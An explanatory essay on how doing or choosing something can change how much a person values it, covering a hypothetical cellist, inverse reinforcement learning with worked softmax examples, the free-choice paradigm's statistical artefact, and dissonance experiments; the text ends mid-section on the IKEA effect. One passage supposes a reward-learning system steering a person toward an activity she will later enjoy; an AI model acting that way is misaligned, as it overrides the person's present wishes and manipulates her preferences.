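# Preference change induced by action: how doing a task can make a person value it more, and what follows for reward learning

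## When doing something makes a person value it more

Action-induced preference change is a change in how much a person values an activity, caused by doing it. For example, someone may start drinking coffee to fit in with friends and end up drinking it for the taste. Social psychologists have long studied a small version of the effect, in which people rate an item higher after choosing it. Economists encountered it in tastes that grow with consumption, such as those for good music and heroin. The effect also matters for AI, because many systems infer what a person wants from what the person does. If the action produced part of the preference, their designers need a way to separate what the person already valued from what the action led them to value.

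Ana, a hypothetical student, starts cello lessons and dislikes them. The instrument squeaks, her fingers hurt, and on most free evenings she would rather read. She keeps going, and after some months she loves playing and chooses the cello over a book most nights. Four explanations fit this story, and they differ on what happened to her preferences.

### Four explanations of Ana's change

The most direct explanation is that the reward itself rose. Playing is worth more to Ana than it was in the first month because she played, and if she had never signed up, she would have had no love of the cello to discover. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, call this an acquired taste and describe several ways it can develop. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere-exposure effect). They also stop noticing what bothered them, and they come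 to enjoy a sensation that is repeatedly paired with something pleasant, as coffee's bitterness is with caffeine. Economists often model such a reward as depending on a habit stock, a running total of past activity that fades with time. The evidence on single choices applies only partly to Ana. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems shape preferences, report from the psychological literature that choosing changes a preference most often when the preference was weak or uncertain to begin with, whereas Ana's early dislike was strong and certain.

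Ana may instead have discovered a preference she already had but did not know about. Chapman and Gneezy give the example of a person who finds the idea of raw fish unappealing, tries sushi and enjoys the first bite. One bite may be enough to find out whether you like sushi, but the cello takes longer because a beginner's first month is a poor sample of what playing is like. The online experiment *Preference discovery* (2025) shows that choices can change even when values do not. The experimenters assigned participants fixed values for fictitious goods, left them with only initial guesses about those values, and let them choose over many rounds. Participants reversed some choices, mainly in the early rounds, and eventually learned most, but not all, of their preferences.

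Those experimenters knew that no value had changed because they had set the values themselves, but with real music nobody knows whether the values stay fixed. Research Features, a magazine about academic research, describes an experiment in which Louis Lévy-Garboua and colleagues had people choose fifty times among four styles of music and rate each piece they heard. Participants settled on stable preferences, sometimes far from the ones they began with. The researchers interpreted this as people discovering latent tastes, but they had assumed from the outset that those tastes existed. The ratings could have been much the same if listening had created the tastes.

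Or Ana simply got better. Scraping through a scale is unpleasant and playing a sarabande is not, and only practice gets her from one to the other. Her tastes could have stayed constant throughout: she always liked making good music and always disliked making bad music. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, gave this idea its mathematics. A person's utility, the economist's measure of how well off their choices leave them, is U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation they enjoy, Z is everything else, and the function U never changes. They produce the appreciation themselves:

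M = M(t, S)

Here t is time spent on music and S is a stock of "music capital", which grows with past appreciation. A larger S makes each hour of music produce more appreciation, so a person enjoys more music as exposure grows, without their tastes changing. Stigler and Becker were arguing against the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who held that hearing good music strengthens the taste for it.

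They concede that their general thesis, that stable tastes can explain lasting patterns of behaviour, cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it illuminates. The thesis is a reasonable working rule for an economist but a weak claim about what happened to Ana, because one can redescribe almost any growth in enjoyment as growth in capital unless someone measures the skill separately.

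The remaining explanation is that playing became automatic, and Ana likes it no more than she did. Chapman and Gneezy, drawing on work by the psychologists Wendy Wood and Dennis Rünger, describe a habit as an association between a setting and a behaviour. A student who cycles home after class every day may set off for home even on an evening when she has dinner plans elsewhere. On this account, Ana picks up the bow because supper has ended and the cello is by the sofa. This conflicts with the statement that she loves playing, unless she or somebody watching her inferred the love from how often she plays. An observer who has only a log of her evenings cannot rule out this explanation.

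More than one of these explanations can apply at once. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) includes a causal diagram in which behaviour affects preference directly and also builds capability, which affects preference because people tend to prefer what comes easily to them. Ana's months of lessons could have changed her preferences in both ways.

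### If the lessons stop, or if someone else made her start

Two changes to the story help distinguish the explanations. In one, Ana's lessons end after she has come to love playing. In the other, she did not choose to begin; a parent insisted, or somebody paid her.

| Explanation | If the lessons stop | If someone else had made her start |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rose | She goes on wanting to play, though the wanting may fade if it depends on recent playing | She comes to love it all the same, unless the change depends on her having chosen it |
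| She learned a preference she already had | She still knows that she likes playing, and the liking lasts | She finds out just as well, but only if the liking was there to find |
| She became more skilled | Her enjoyment drops as her playing gets rusty and returns with practice | She enjoys it once she is good enough |
| Playing became automatic | She stops playing once the usual cue has gone, and does not miss it | The same habit forms, and she reports no more liking than at the start |

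Pressure doesn't separate the explanations sharply, because Ana ends up playing under most of them. The difference would show up across many people, such as a hundred reluctant beginners who took lessons for a year. If lessons only uncover likings, the beginners who had none would like playing no more than they did at the start, but many of them would come to like it if exposure itself raises the reward. Chapman and Gneezy leave open whether an outside incentive is enough to change a taste or whether the person must also decide to change it.

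The answer matters for judging whoever did the pushing. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, show that people are less likely to learn their preference for something they initially think poorly of, because trying it means giving up something else, and that their choices can settle permanently on something other than what they would really prefer. A parent who forced Ana to take the first lessons corrected such a mistake if she already had the preference, but gave her a new want if the lessons raised her reward.

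Survey data on music lessons give weak evidence about whether a liking lasts after people stop the activity. CultureCase (2025), a digest of arts research from King's College London, summarises a study by Loretta Ho, Blair Wheaton and Shyon Baumann of just under 5,000 Americans who answered a national arts survey in 1997. People who had taken music lessons at any age were more likely to like classical music and opera, and the likelihood rose with the length of exposure, even when it had been interrupted. This is slight evidence that the liking is not purely habit. But people who would have liked classical music anyway are also more likely to have taken lessons, and a survey that asks everyone once cannot separate this from an effect of the lessons. The survey also measured liking for listening, which needs less upkeep than playing.

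Chapman and Gneezy suggest another test for whether a person likes an activity or only its outcome, which is to ask whether they would press a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity. If Ana plays for the applause, or for the company of her quartet, she will press it. In that case she has found a new way to get something she always wanted, and her liking for playing itself has not changed.

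### Reward functions and how machines learn them

A reward function assigns a number to each action or outcome according to how much the person values it. In some tasks the designer can write the numbers down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A program can then improve by trial and error, seeking the highest total. The numbers are less obvious for cleaning a table, or for how Ana should spend her evenings.

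Reward learning tries to infer a person's rewards from their choices, ratings or demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this using observed behaviour and an assumption about how the person turns rewards into actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, gives the example of an expert who drives routes through a city. The learner searches for the reward function that best explains those routes, and can then plan journeys the expert never made. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of takes a similar approach, using 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

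The assumption about how rewards become actions is the rationality model. "Always picks the best option" is one such model, but a single odd choice refutes it, so most work uses a softer one, the softmax or Boltzmann rule. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × reward). For two options, cello and book, that means

P(cello) = exp(β × r_cello) / [exp(β × r_cello) + exp(β × r_book)]

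The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the better option. If an action has later consequences, the formula uses the long-run value of choosing it instead of the immediate reward. Rawat and Rust show that economists reach the same formula from a different assumption, that people choose perfectly but respond to passing circumstances the observer cannot see. For example, when Ana occasionally makes what looks like the wrong choice, she may have a headache that the log does not record.

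In an invented example, β is 1 and an evening with a book is worth 1 to Ana. In the first month the cello is worth −1, so she plays with probability exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.37 / (0.37 + 2.72), or about 12 per cent. Months later the cello is worth 2, and the probability is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent.

IRL runs this calculation backwards, from the percentages to the rewards, and the answer is not unique. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves every percentage unchanged, as does doubling both rewards and halving β. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* states that several reward functions may lead to the same best behaviour, and Franklin and colleagues note that behaviour alone cannot determine the rationality model either. In such cases of underdetermination, two or more accounts of what a person wants fit the same observations equally well.

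### One reward function that does not change

Most reward learning also assumes, usually without comment, that a person's reward function stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) observes that existing alignment techniques represent human preferences with one static reward function, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) still finds assumptions of this kind in alignment methods. One reason for the assumption, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is that once rewards may vary, the ambiguity already present in IRL can return at every time step. If a learner could suppose that Ana's rewards changed every evening, it could explain any log of her behavior but could not predict what she would do next.

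Ana's changing preference breaks the assumption of a fixed reward function. Suppose a learner sees 100 evenings from the early period, when she played the cello on 12, and 100 from the later period, when she played on 73. Because it assumes a single fixed reward function, it pools the evenings, and Ana played on 85 of the 200, or 42.5 per cent. Under the softmax model with β at 1, the difference in reward between the cello and reading that best fits this is ln(0.425/0.575), about −0.3, so the learner concludes that Ana mildly prefers reading. This is wrong for both periods, because she strongly preferred reading at first, by 2, and later preferred the cello by 1.

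Allowing for change helps, but the learner must still identify what changed. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. In one of their models, the person chooses with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward), and the estimate approaches a fixed true reward. If Ana's estimate is −1 early and 2 later, with a true value of 2 throughout, the model again gives 12 per cent and 73 per cent. If skill explains the change, a fixed function that scores bad playing at −1 and good playing at 2 gives the same figures. If habit explains it, the cello may still be worth −1 to her even though she plays on 73 evenings in 100, in which case the softmax rule no longer describes her choices.

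Simulations suggest that a reward learner does badly if it ignores the fact that the person it observes is still learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people moving about a small grid under one of 25 possible reward functions, so a reward learner with no evidence would give the true one a probability of 4 per cent. When the reward learner treated a person who was still learning as unchanging, 181 demonstrations barely raised that probability. A reward learner that modelled the person as learning did better, even with the details wrong. In one set of runs, it gave the true function a probability of at least 20 per cent across a broad range of mistaken settings. Changes in behaviour can even be informative, since someone who gets an apple and then switches to the other option reveals a liking for bananas that steady behaviour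 may not. However, the simulated people's reward functions never changed, so the results apply to Ana if she was learning, but not if her reward rose.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with the person's current "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. On that definition, Ana's reward function changes even if she only discovered a liking she had always had, because her beliefs changed. One can still write a single fixed function by making the cognitive state one of its inputs, but they point out that this leaves open whose evaluation should count when the person before and the person after disagree.

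A record like Ana's leaves open whether playing the cello changed how much she valued it, or changed only what she knew, what she could do, or what she does without thinking. A learner should interpret the record differently in each case. If Ana discovered that she already liked the cello, her early refusals were mistakes and the learner should discount them. If the reward rose, her refusals accurately reflected what she wanted at the time, and a system that had steered her to the cello because she would later enjoy it would have overridden those wishes.

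## The free-choice experiment: does choosing an item raise its value?

Ana had months of lessons, so her skill, habits and knowledge of her own tastes could all change along with how much she valued playing. Choosing between two posters is simpler to study because it takes only a few seconds, which is too short to build skill or habit. The psychologist Jack Brehm published the standard experiment, the free-choice paradigm, in 1956. Izuma and Murayama (2013) describe its three steps in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Participants first rate how much they like items such as music albums, foods or jobs. The experimenter then asks each participant to choose between two items that they rated alike. Finally, participants rate every item again.

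Brehm and many researchers who repeated his experiment found that people tend to rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected item lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives and measure it by adding the rise in the chosen item's rating to the fall in the rejected one's. If a person gives two albums a 7, picks one, and then rates the pair 8 and 6, the spreading is 2. It is usually larger when the person likes both items equally than when the choice is easy because they like one and dislike the other.

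For about fifty years most psychologists took spreading as evidence that choosing changes preferences. They explained it with cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Someone who turns down an album they liked feels a little of this discomfort, and can end it by deciding that the album wasn't so good.

### Spreading when no preference has changed

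Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment would show spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so a person who gives two albums a 7 may still like one a little more, and will usually choose that one. The second rating is another noisy measure of the same preferences, so it will tend to be higher for the chosen album, because the person usually liked it more to begin with.

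In an invented example, 100 people each give posters A and B a 7. For 40 of them the rating is accurate. Another 30 really value A at 8 and B at 6, and the remaining 30 value A at 6 and B at 8. These values never change, and the second ratings are accurate on average. Of the 60 people with a preference, 80 per cent (48 people) choose the poster they like more. Their second ratings average 8 for the chosen poster and 6 for the rejected one, a spreading of +2. The other 12 choose against their preference and have a spreading of −2. The 40 people who like the posters equally have an average spreading of zero. The average across all 100 people is (48 × 2 − 12 × 2) / 100 = 0.72 points. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that choosing a poster had raised its value.

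A version of the experiment for four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom, had the same fault. The children chose between two of three items that they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected item and the third one. They picked the rejected item only 37 per cent of the time, while children who were given the first item instead of choosing it picked the other item 53 per cent of the time. Chen and Risen show that 50 per cent is the wrong benchmark if the children had even slight preferences to begin with, so the low figure need not mean that rejection lowered the item's value. There are six possible orders of preference among items A, B and C, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of the three that rank A above B (ABC, ACB or CAB). Only the first of these ranks B above C, so one would expect the child to choose B over C about a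 third of the time even if choosing changed no preferences.

Izuma and Murayama simulated the adult experiment with ten artificial participants. Each had fixed true preferences for 80 items, and the program added random noise whenever they rated the items or chose between them. Over 10,000 repetitions, items that started with equal ratings spread apart after the choice. Easy choices produced no noticeable spreading, because the first ratings had already shown which item the participant preferred. Researchers had treated this difference between hard and easy choices as a sign of dissonance, but the simulation produced it without any change in preferences. The artefact shrinks as choices become more random, since a random choice carries no information about preference. Noise in the ratings enlarges it up to a point, after which the second rating becomes too noisy for the true difference to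 show.

Chen and Risen measured the artefact in an experiment with eighty University of Chicago students. The students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the two they had first placed seventh and ninth. Half chose between the two rankings, and half chose after the second, when the choice could no longer affect either ranking. Spreading averaged 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference well within chance. Most of the apparent effect of choosing was therefore present in students who had not yet chosen.

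Earlier researchers often used a control group that ranked the items twice without choosing between the critical pair. They dropped anyone in the choice group who picked the lower-ranked item, typically about a quarter of participants. They were therefore comparing people whose choice matched their ranking with a control group that still included people who would have chosen the lower-ranked item. When Chen and Risen analysed their own data this way, they found a statistically significant effect of choosing (p = 0.046).

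The participants in that study made twelve choices and knew that they would take home only one of the prints they picked, so perhaps the critical choice did not matter enough to cause discomfort. Chen and Risen ran a second study with 100 people who made only two choices and expected to receive the print they picked each time. Spreading was 1.94 places when the choice came between the rankings and 0.94 when it came last. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), so choosing may still have an effect beyond the artefact. The artefact objection does not apply to experiments in which every participant agrees to do the same task, but it does apply to shopping records, where people may buy a brand repeatedly only because they liked it from the start.

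### The error in the proof

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that stable preferences always produce positive spreading in this experiment. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in it. If the gap between the two items is D in the first rating and G in the second, measured in the same direction, a person who chooses the item they first rated higher has a spreading of G − D, and a person who chooses the other item has a spreading of D − G. The proof assumes that G equals D on average if preferences are stable. But when ratings are noisy, a large first gap is often partly due to chance, so the second gap tends to be smaller.

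This can push spreading below zero. Suppose somebody rates two posters 8 and 6 when their true values are 7 and 6. They will probably choose the first poster and rate it 7 the next time, and the experimenter will record a spreading of −1. In a small model by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, each rating is one point too high with probability β and one point too low with the same probability, and people choose against their true preference with probability ε. If β is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the average spreading is +0.47 for items that start with equal ratings and −0.2 for items that start two points apart.

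The conclusion does hold for items that start with equal ratings, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove it correctly. They need to assume only that ratings are right on average, that people choose what they prefer more often than not, that errors in ratings and choices are independent, and that equal ratings do not always mean equal liking. Each person with a real preference then adds the size of that preference, multiplied by the difference between the probability of choosing in line with it and the probability of choosing against it. In the poster example this is 0.6 × 2 × (0.8 − 0.2), again 0.72.

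Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the free-choice paradigm is flawed, but they think the older experiments still provide some evidence of preference change. They argue that if those experiments had measured only noise, some should have found negative spreading, but almost all found positive spreading. This argument is weaker than the mathematics behind it. Alós-Ferrer and Shi acknowledge that experiments based on dissonance theory typically use items with close ratings, where the artefact is positive, and that journals may have left negative results unpublished. Chen and Risen also had experimental evidence to support their proof, since students who chose only after ranking the prints twice showed positive spreading with prints ranked two places apart.

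### Experiments that remove the artefact

A common correction is to have some participants choose after both ratings. Lee and Daunizeau used it in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, where 123 people rated 108 sweet snacks and chose between pairs of them. Spreading was 5.0 points on the rating scale for people who chose between the ratings and 2.6 for people who chose after both, so about half of what Brehm's original design would have counted as preference change was artefact. An earlier brain-imaging study by Izuma and colleagues found a similar difference in ratings, and the same pattern in the activity of the ventral striatum, a brain area involved in reward.

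Another correction is to have people believe they are choosing when they are not. Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see. The screen showed nonsense strings of letters for two milliseconds, so the participants' choices could not reflect any preference. They still rated a destination higher afterwards if they thought they had picked it. When a computer openly made the choice for them, their ratings did not change, so receiving an option was not enough to raise its rating. Izuma and Murayama, who review the study, note that this result and the one from the brain-imaging study are significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in just one direction.

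Egan, Bloom and Santos tried the blind version with four-year-olds, who chose without knowing what the objects were, and gave capuchins only the illusion of a choice. Both methods remove the information that a real choice carries. But the researchers tested the children's new preferences with another blind choice, which cannot show what a child prefers. They tested the monkeys' preferences with ten ordinary choices, any of which might have changed those preferences again if choosing has that effect. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the effect appears in young children or other animals.

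Sharot and colleagues also tested whether the change lasts, but the evidence that it does is thin. People rated holiday destinations before choosing, shortly afterwards and three years later. For comparison, they made some of the choices only at the end. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) cites the study as evidence that the change can be long-lasting. Izuma and Murayama question this because choices made three years later may be more or less noisy than those made on the first day. If so, they produce a different amount of artefact and are a poor comparison. Sharot and colleagues also did not report a significant difference between the two conditions after three years, although there was one on the first day.

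Researchers usually compare these results using Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An older meta-analysis of 18 free-choice studies, most of them open to Chen and Risen's objection, estimated the effect at 0.61. Izuma and Murayama combined four results from corrected designs and got 0.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with artefact-free designs and 2,191 participants in total. They found an effect of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that publication bias explained it. The intervals of the two corrected estimates overlap, so the estimates are compatible, but the second deserves more weight because it draws on far more studies.

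These are averages, and one person's spreading is not a good measure of how far that person's preferences moved. Izuma and Murayama estimate from the brain-imaging data that spreading in the traditional design accounts for only about 28 per cent of the differences between people in true preference change.

### A test with real money

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) looked for the effect in a setting closer to economics, a preregistered experiment with lotteries that paid real money, and did not find it. They criticized the psychological studies for measuring ratings rather than people's later choices, which are what matter to economists. They also objected that the options were often vague and hypothetical, such as a holiday known only by the name of the place, and that many of the experiments relied on deceiving participants.

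In the first stage each participant made eight choices between a target lottery and a variant of it. One target, for example, paid £4.70 with 32 per cent probability and £1.50 otherwise. In one group the variant was plainly worse, perhaps with a top prize 20 pence lower, so participants would pick the target. In the other group the variant was plainly better, so they would reject the target. Because the experimenters assigned the groups at random, they controlled who chose the target without lying to anyone, and they could learn nothing from the choice about a participant's tastes except a liking for more money. In the second stage participants chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse.

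If choosing a lottery makes a person value it more, the first group should have picked the targets more often in the second stage. Among the 586 participants in the main analysis, those who had chosen the targets earlier picked them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them and 6.06 for a third group who had never seen them. There was also no effect among the harder pairs, where people were close to indifferent and a small change in value should have been easiest to detect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had planned for 650 participants so they could detect an effect of 0.2, but they excluded more people than expected for choosing a plainly worse lottery in the first stage. A sample of 586 would still almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the 0.40 in the meta-analysis.

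The two findings conflict only if one expects every choice to raise the value of the thing chosen. Enisman and colleagues pooled studies in which people mostly chose between items they liked about equally and then rated them. In the lottery experiment the first choice involved no sacrifice, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that the effect may require a sacrifice. A lottery's value is also easier to judge than a holiday's, because its sums and probabilities are stated. This fits Kanwal and Tran's report that, in the wider literature, choosing mostly affects preferences that were weak or uncertain. The laboratory effect is therefore a poor guide to choices between options whose value people can easily work out.

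### Why choosing might change a preference

According to dissonance theory, preferences change after the choice. The rejected item had good points and the chosen one had flaws, and the person plays both down to feel more comfortable. The theory easily explains the result with lotteries, since nobody regrets taking the larger prize. It also fits the blind-choice study, if people felt they had to justify a choice they believed they had made. But much of its older support is now doubtful. One of its main predictions was more spreading after hard choices, and the artefact also produces this. Researchers had also found spreading in people with amnesia and concluded that a person need not remember a choice to justify it. But spreading also appears in people who choose only after the second rating, when they have no choice to remember.

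Lee and Daunizeau argue that much of the change in value happens while the person is still deciding. If two snacks seem equally good, the person thinks harder about both, notices things they had overlooked, and revises their estimates until one snack is clearly ahead, then chooses it. On this account, a reward learner should trust the choice more than the first rating, because the choice came after more thought. The change is closer to learning one's own preference than to a reward that rises because of the action.

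To separate this account from dissonance, Lee and Daunizeau asked participants how certain they were of each rating and how confident they were in each choice. If people re-evaluate while deciding, spreading should be larger when they were unsure of their first ratings, because they have more to work out, and when they end up confident in the choice, because the re-evaluation succeeded. Lee and Daunizeau expected dissonance to produce the opposite pattern, although they acknowledge that nobody had stated those predictions before and that others may dispute them. The results matched the re-evaluation predictions. But noise could produce the same pattern, since an unsure person probably gives noisier first ratings, and a confident choice suggests a real difference that those ratings missed. The comparison with people who chose last is therefore as necessary here as it was for Brehm's design.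 Re-evaluation also cannot explain the blind-choice result, because nonsense letters give a person nothing to re-evaluate.

The remaining explanation, which goes back to the psychologist Daryl Bem, is that people work out what they like partly from what they do, as they would with a stranger. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a brand of shampoo but forgets that it was on special offer, so she assumes she had a good reason and buys it again. This can happen without any discomfort if she doesn't remember why she chose the shampoo. It would also explain why the lotteries had no effect, since the participants could see why they had picked a lottery.

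Hornsby and Love turned a version of this idea into a mathematical model. A person's taste is a point in a space of attributes, such as the bitterness of a beer and the colour of its label. The closer an option lies to that point, the more likely the person is to choose it, with probabilities given by the same softmax rule that reward learners use. After each choice, the point moves towards the chosen option's attributes and away from the rejected option's, and it moves further if the choice was improbable given the person's earlier taste. In a simulation with two kinds of option that differed on only one attribute, a simulated person started out indifferent, happened to choose one kind more often at first, and ended up strongly preferring it.

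In this model, choosing an item changes how much a person likes both that item and others with the same attributes. Hornsby and Love tested this by asking people to choose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The candidates then revealed a position on an issue such as abortion, and participants were more likely to agree with the candidate they had picked, whether the position was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. Participants may have been trusting a candidate they already felt attached to instead of inferring their own views from their vote. Either way, an observer who explained the votes by the opinions people held afterwards would reverse cause and effect, because participants had voted on trivial grounds.

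## Tedious tasks, effort and payment: how people value work they have done

People may also come to value things they have had to work for. In a second family of experiments, much of it also shaped by dissonance theory, people do something dull, embarrassing or laborious and then rate either the task or what it got them. Which one they rate matters to a reward learner, because a person can come to like the product of some work, or the group it let them join, without liking the work itself any better.

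### Paying people to praise a dull task

In the best-known experiment, reported in Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), 71 male Stanford students spent an hour on work designed to be tedious. For half an hour, each student used one hand to repeatedly fill a tray with 12 spools and empty it. For the other half-hour, he gave 48 square pegs a quarter turn, again and again.

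The experimenter then told some of the students that the next participant was waiting, but that the person who usually told newcomers how enjoyable the tasks were could not come. He asked these students to do it instead, for pay. Some received $1 and others $20. The newcomer was really an assistant, who listened and agreed. A control group did the same hour of work but did not praise it to anyone. Finally, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The students thought this was a separate survey by the psychology department.

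The control group's average rating was −0.45. Students who had praised the tasks for $20 averaged −0.05, about the same, but those who had praised them for $1 averaged +1.35. The difference between the two paid groups was significant at the 0.03 level.

Festinger and Carlsmith had predicted this. In their theory the discomfort a person feels depends on the ratio

D / (D + C)

where D is the sum of the thoughts that clash with what the person did, and C is the sum of the thoughts that justify it. In an invented example, telling the lie creates a D of 4. One dollar is a poor justification, say a C of 1, so the ratio is 0.8. If twenty dollars gives a C of 12, the ratio falls to 0.25. The student with one dollar has more discomfort to get rid of, and can do so by deciding that the pegs were quite interesting.

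They also tested another explanation, that the students paid $1 had praised the tasks more inventively and so persuaded themselves that the tasks were enjoyable. Raters who did not know how much each student had been paid scored recordings of the conversations, and they rated the students paid $20 slightly higher on all five measures.

A weaker point is that they dropped 11 students, including some who saw through the story, refused the money or told the newcomer the truth. By their counts, they dropped seven of the 27 students in the $1 group and four of the 24 in the $20 group. If the students who would not lie disliked the tasks most, dropping them raised the averages, especially in the $1 group, where more were dropped.

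Every student, including those in the control group, did the dull work, so the experiment cannot show how an hour of turning pegs changes how much a person likes doing it. The researchers varied only whether a student praised the work and how much he was paid for praising it. Their closest measure of the work's future appeal was whether the student said he would like to take part in a similar experiment. The average answers were −0.62 for the control group, +1.20 for the $1 group and −0.25 for the $20 group, but none of these differences reached the usual threshold for significance, and stating a wish to take part required nothing further of the student.

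### The replication in 39 laboratories

Psychologists call this design "induced compliance". Later researchers mostly varied the participant's freedom instead of the payment, reasoning that being told to do something justifies it as well as $20 does. Typically they asked students to write an essay supporting a policy the students opposed, and either stressed that they could refuse or instructed them to write it. According to the theory, students who felt free to refuse should change their minds more.

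*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this prediction. It was based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had 30 participants and found a very large effect (d = 2.40). The researchers recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed data from 3,822 of them. Most were assigned to write in favour of higher tuition fees. One group of these students was reminded that they were free to decline, and another was simply told to write. A third group, also free to decline, wrote about neutral policies.

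Students in the free group felt much freer to refuse, as intended, but this made no difference to their opinion of the policy afterwards. On a nine-point scale of agreement with the policy, the free group averaged 2.60 and the instructed group 2.66 (d = −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Both groups were more favourable than the students who wrote neutral essays, who averaged 2.14 (d = 0.26 for the free group).

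Most laboratories had also asked the students' opinion at least a week earlier. Since then, the free group had moved 1.00 point towards the policy and the instructed group 0.97. Students who wrote neutral essays had moved 0.47, so about half of the apparent change occurred even without arguing for the policy. As with the rating artefact in the free-choice experiments, comparing the same people before and after would have overstated the effect.

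It is unclear whether dissonance explains the remaining change. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote neutral essays. Within the free group, however, the more uncomfortable students were less favourable to the policy afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with dissonance theory. Students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out with their data.

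The replication tested the same prediction as the 1959 experiment, that people change their minds more when they have less outside justification for what they did, but nobody turned pegs and the payment did not vary. The original evidence for that prediction was also imprecise. With 20 students in each group, the difference between $1 and $20 is a d of about 0.7, and values from nearly zero to about 1.3 are compatible with the data. The $1 result is best treated as unconfirmed. In the replication, arguing for something did change people's minds slightly, whether or not they felt free to refuse. In *When replication fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) add that much of the dissonance literature has the same weaknesses, with samples too small for the effects researchers were looking for and little sharing of data and methods.

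### Unpleasant initiations

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, looks for evidence outside the laboratory, in military conscription and fraternity hazing. Comparing members of such groups raises a problem that Aronson and Mills described in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). Members of a club with a harsh initiation may like it more because only the keenest applicants were willing to go through with it. Such lasting differences between people, called heterogeneity, can look exactly like an effect of the initiation.

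Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women for discussions about the psychology of sex and assigned their initiations at random. Before joining, a third of them had to read twelve obscene words and two explicit passages from novels aloud to the experimenter, supposedly to check that embarrassment would not hold them back. Another third read five milder words, such as "virgin", and the rest read nothing. All of them then listened through headphones to what they thought was their new group talking, but was actually a recording about animal behaviour that the researchers had made as dull as they could.

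Each woman rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The totals averaged 195.3 after the harsh test, 171.1 after the mild one and 166.7 with no test. The control group's two printed subtotals add up to 170.1, not 166.7, but the gap to the harsh test is large either way. Aronson and Mills concluded that people who suffer to get something value it more, which psychologists call effort justification.

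The women rated the group, though, and nobody asked whether they had come to enjoy reading obscenities to a stranger. Aronson and Mills thought they had not. They argued that the harsh test was too unpleasant for a woman to ease her discomfort by deciding it was not so bad, so she improved her opinion of the group instead. If they are right, the group gained value because the test stayed unpleasant.

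At least one later attempt, *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, did not find the effect. People who went through a harsh initiation identified with their group no more than those who went through a mild one, and their ratings of the discussion did not differ significantly. The experiment was not an exact repeat, because it also rewarded about half of the participants for completing the initiation and mainly measured identification with the group.

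### Valuing what one has built

Aronson and Mills used an ordeal, but ordinary labour may have a similar effect. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, named the effect after the furniture company whose customers assemble what they buy. In their first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected an assembled one, and then bid for it. The experimenters drew a price at random and sold the box at that price to anyone who had bid at least that much, so students had no reason to bid less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average and the others $0.48. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 against 2.50 on a seven-point scale.

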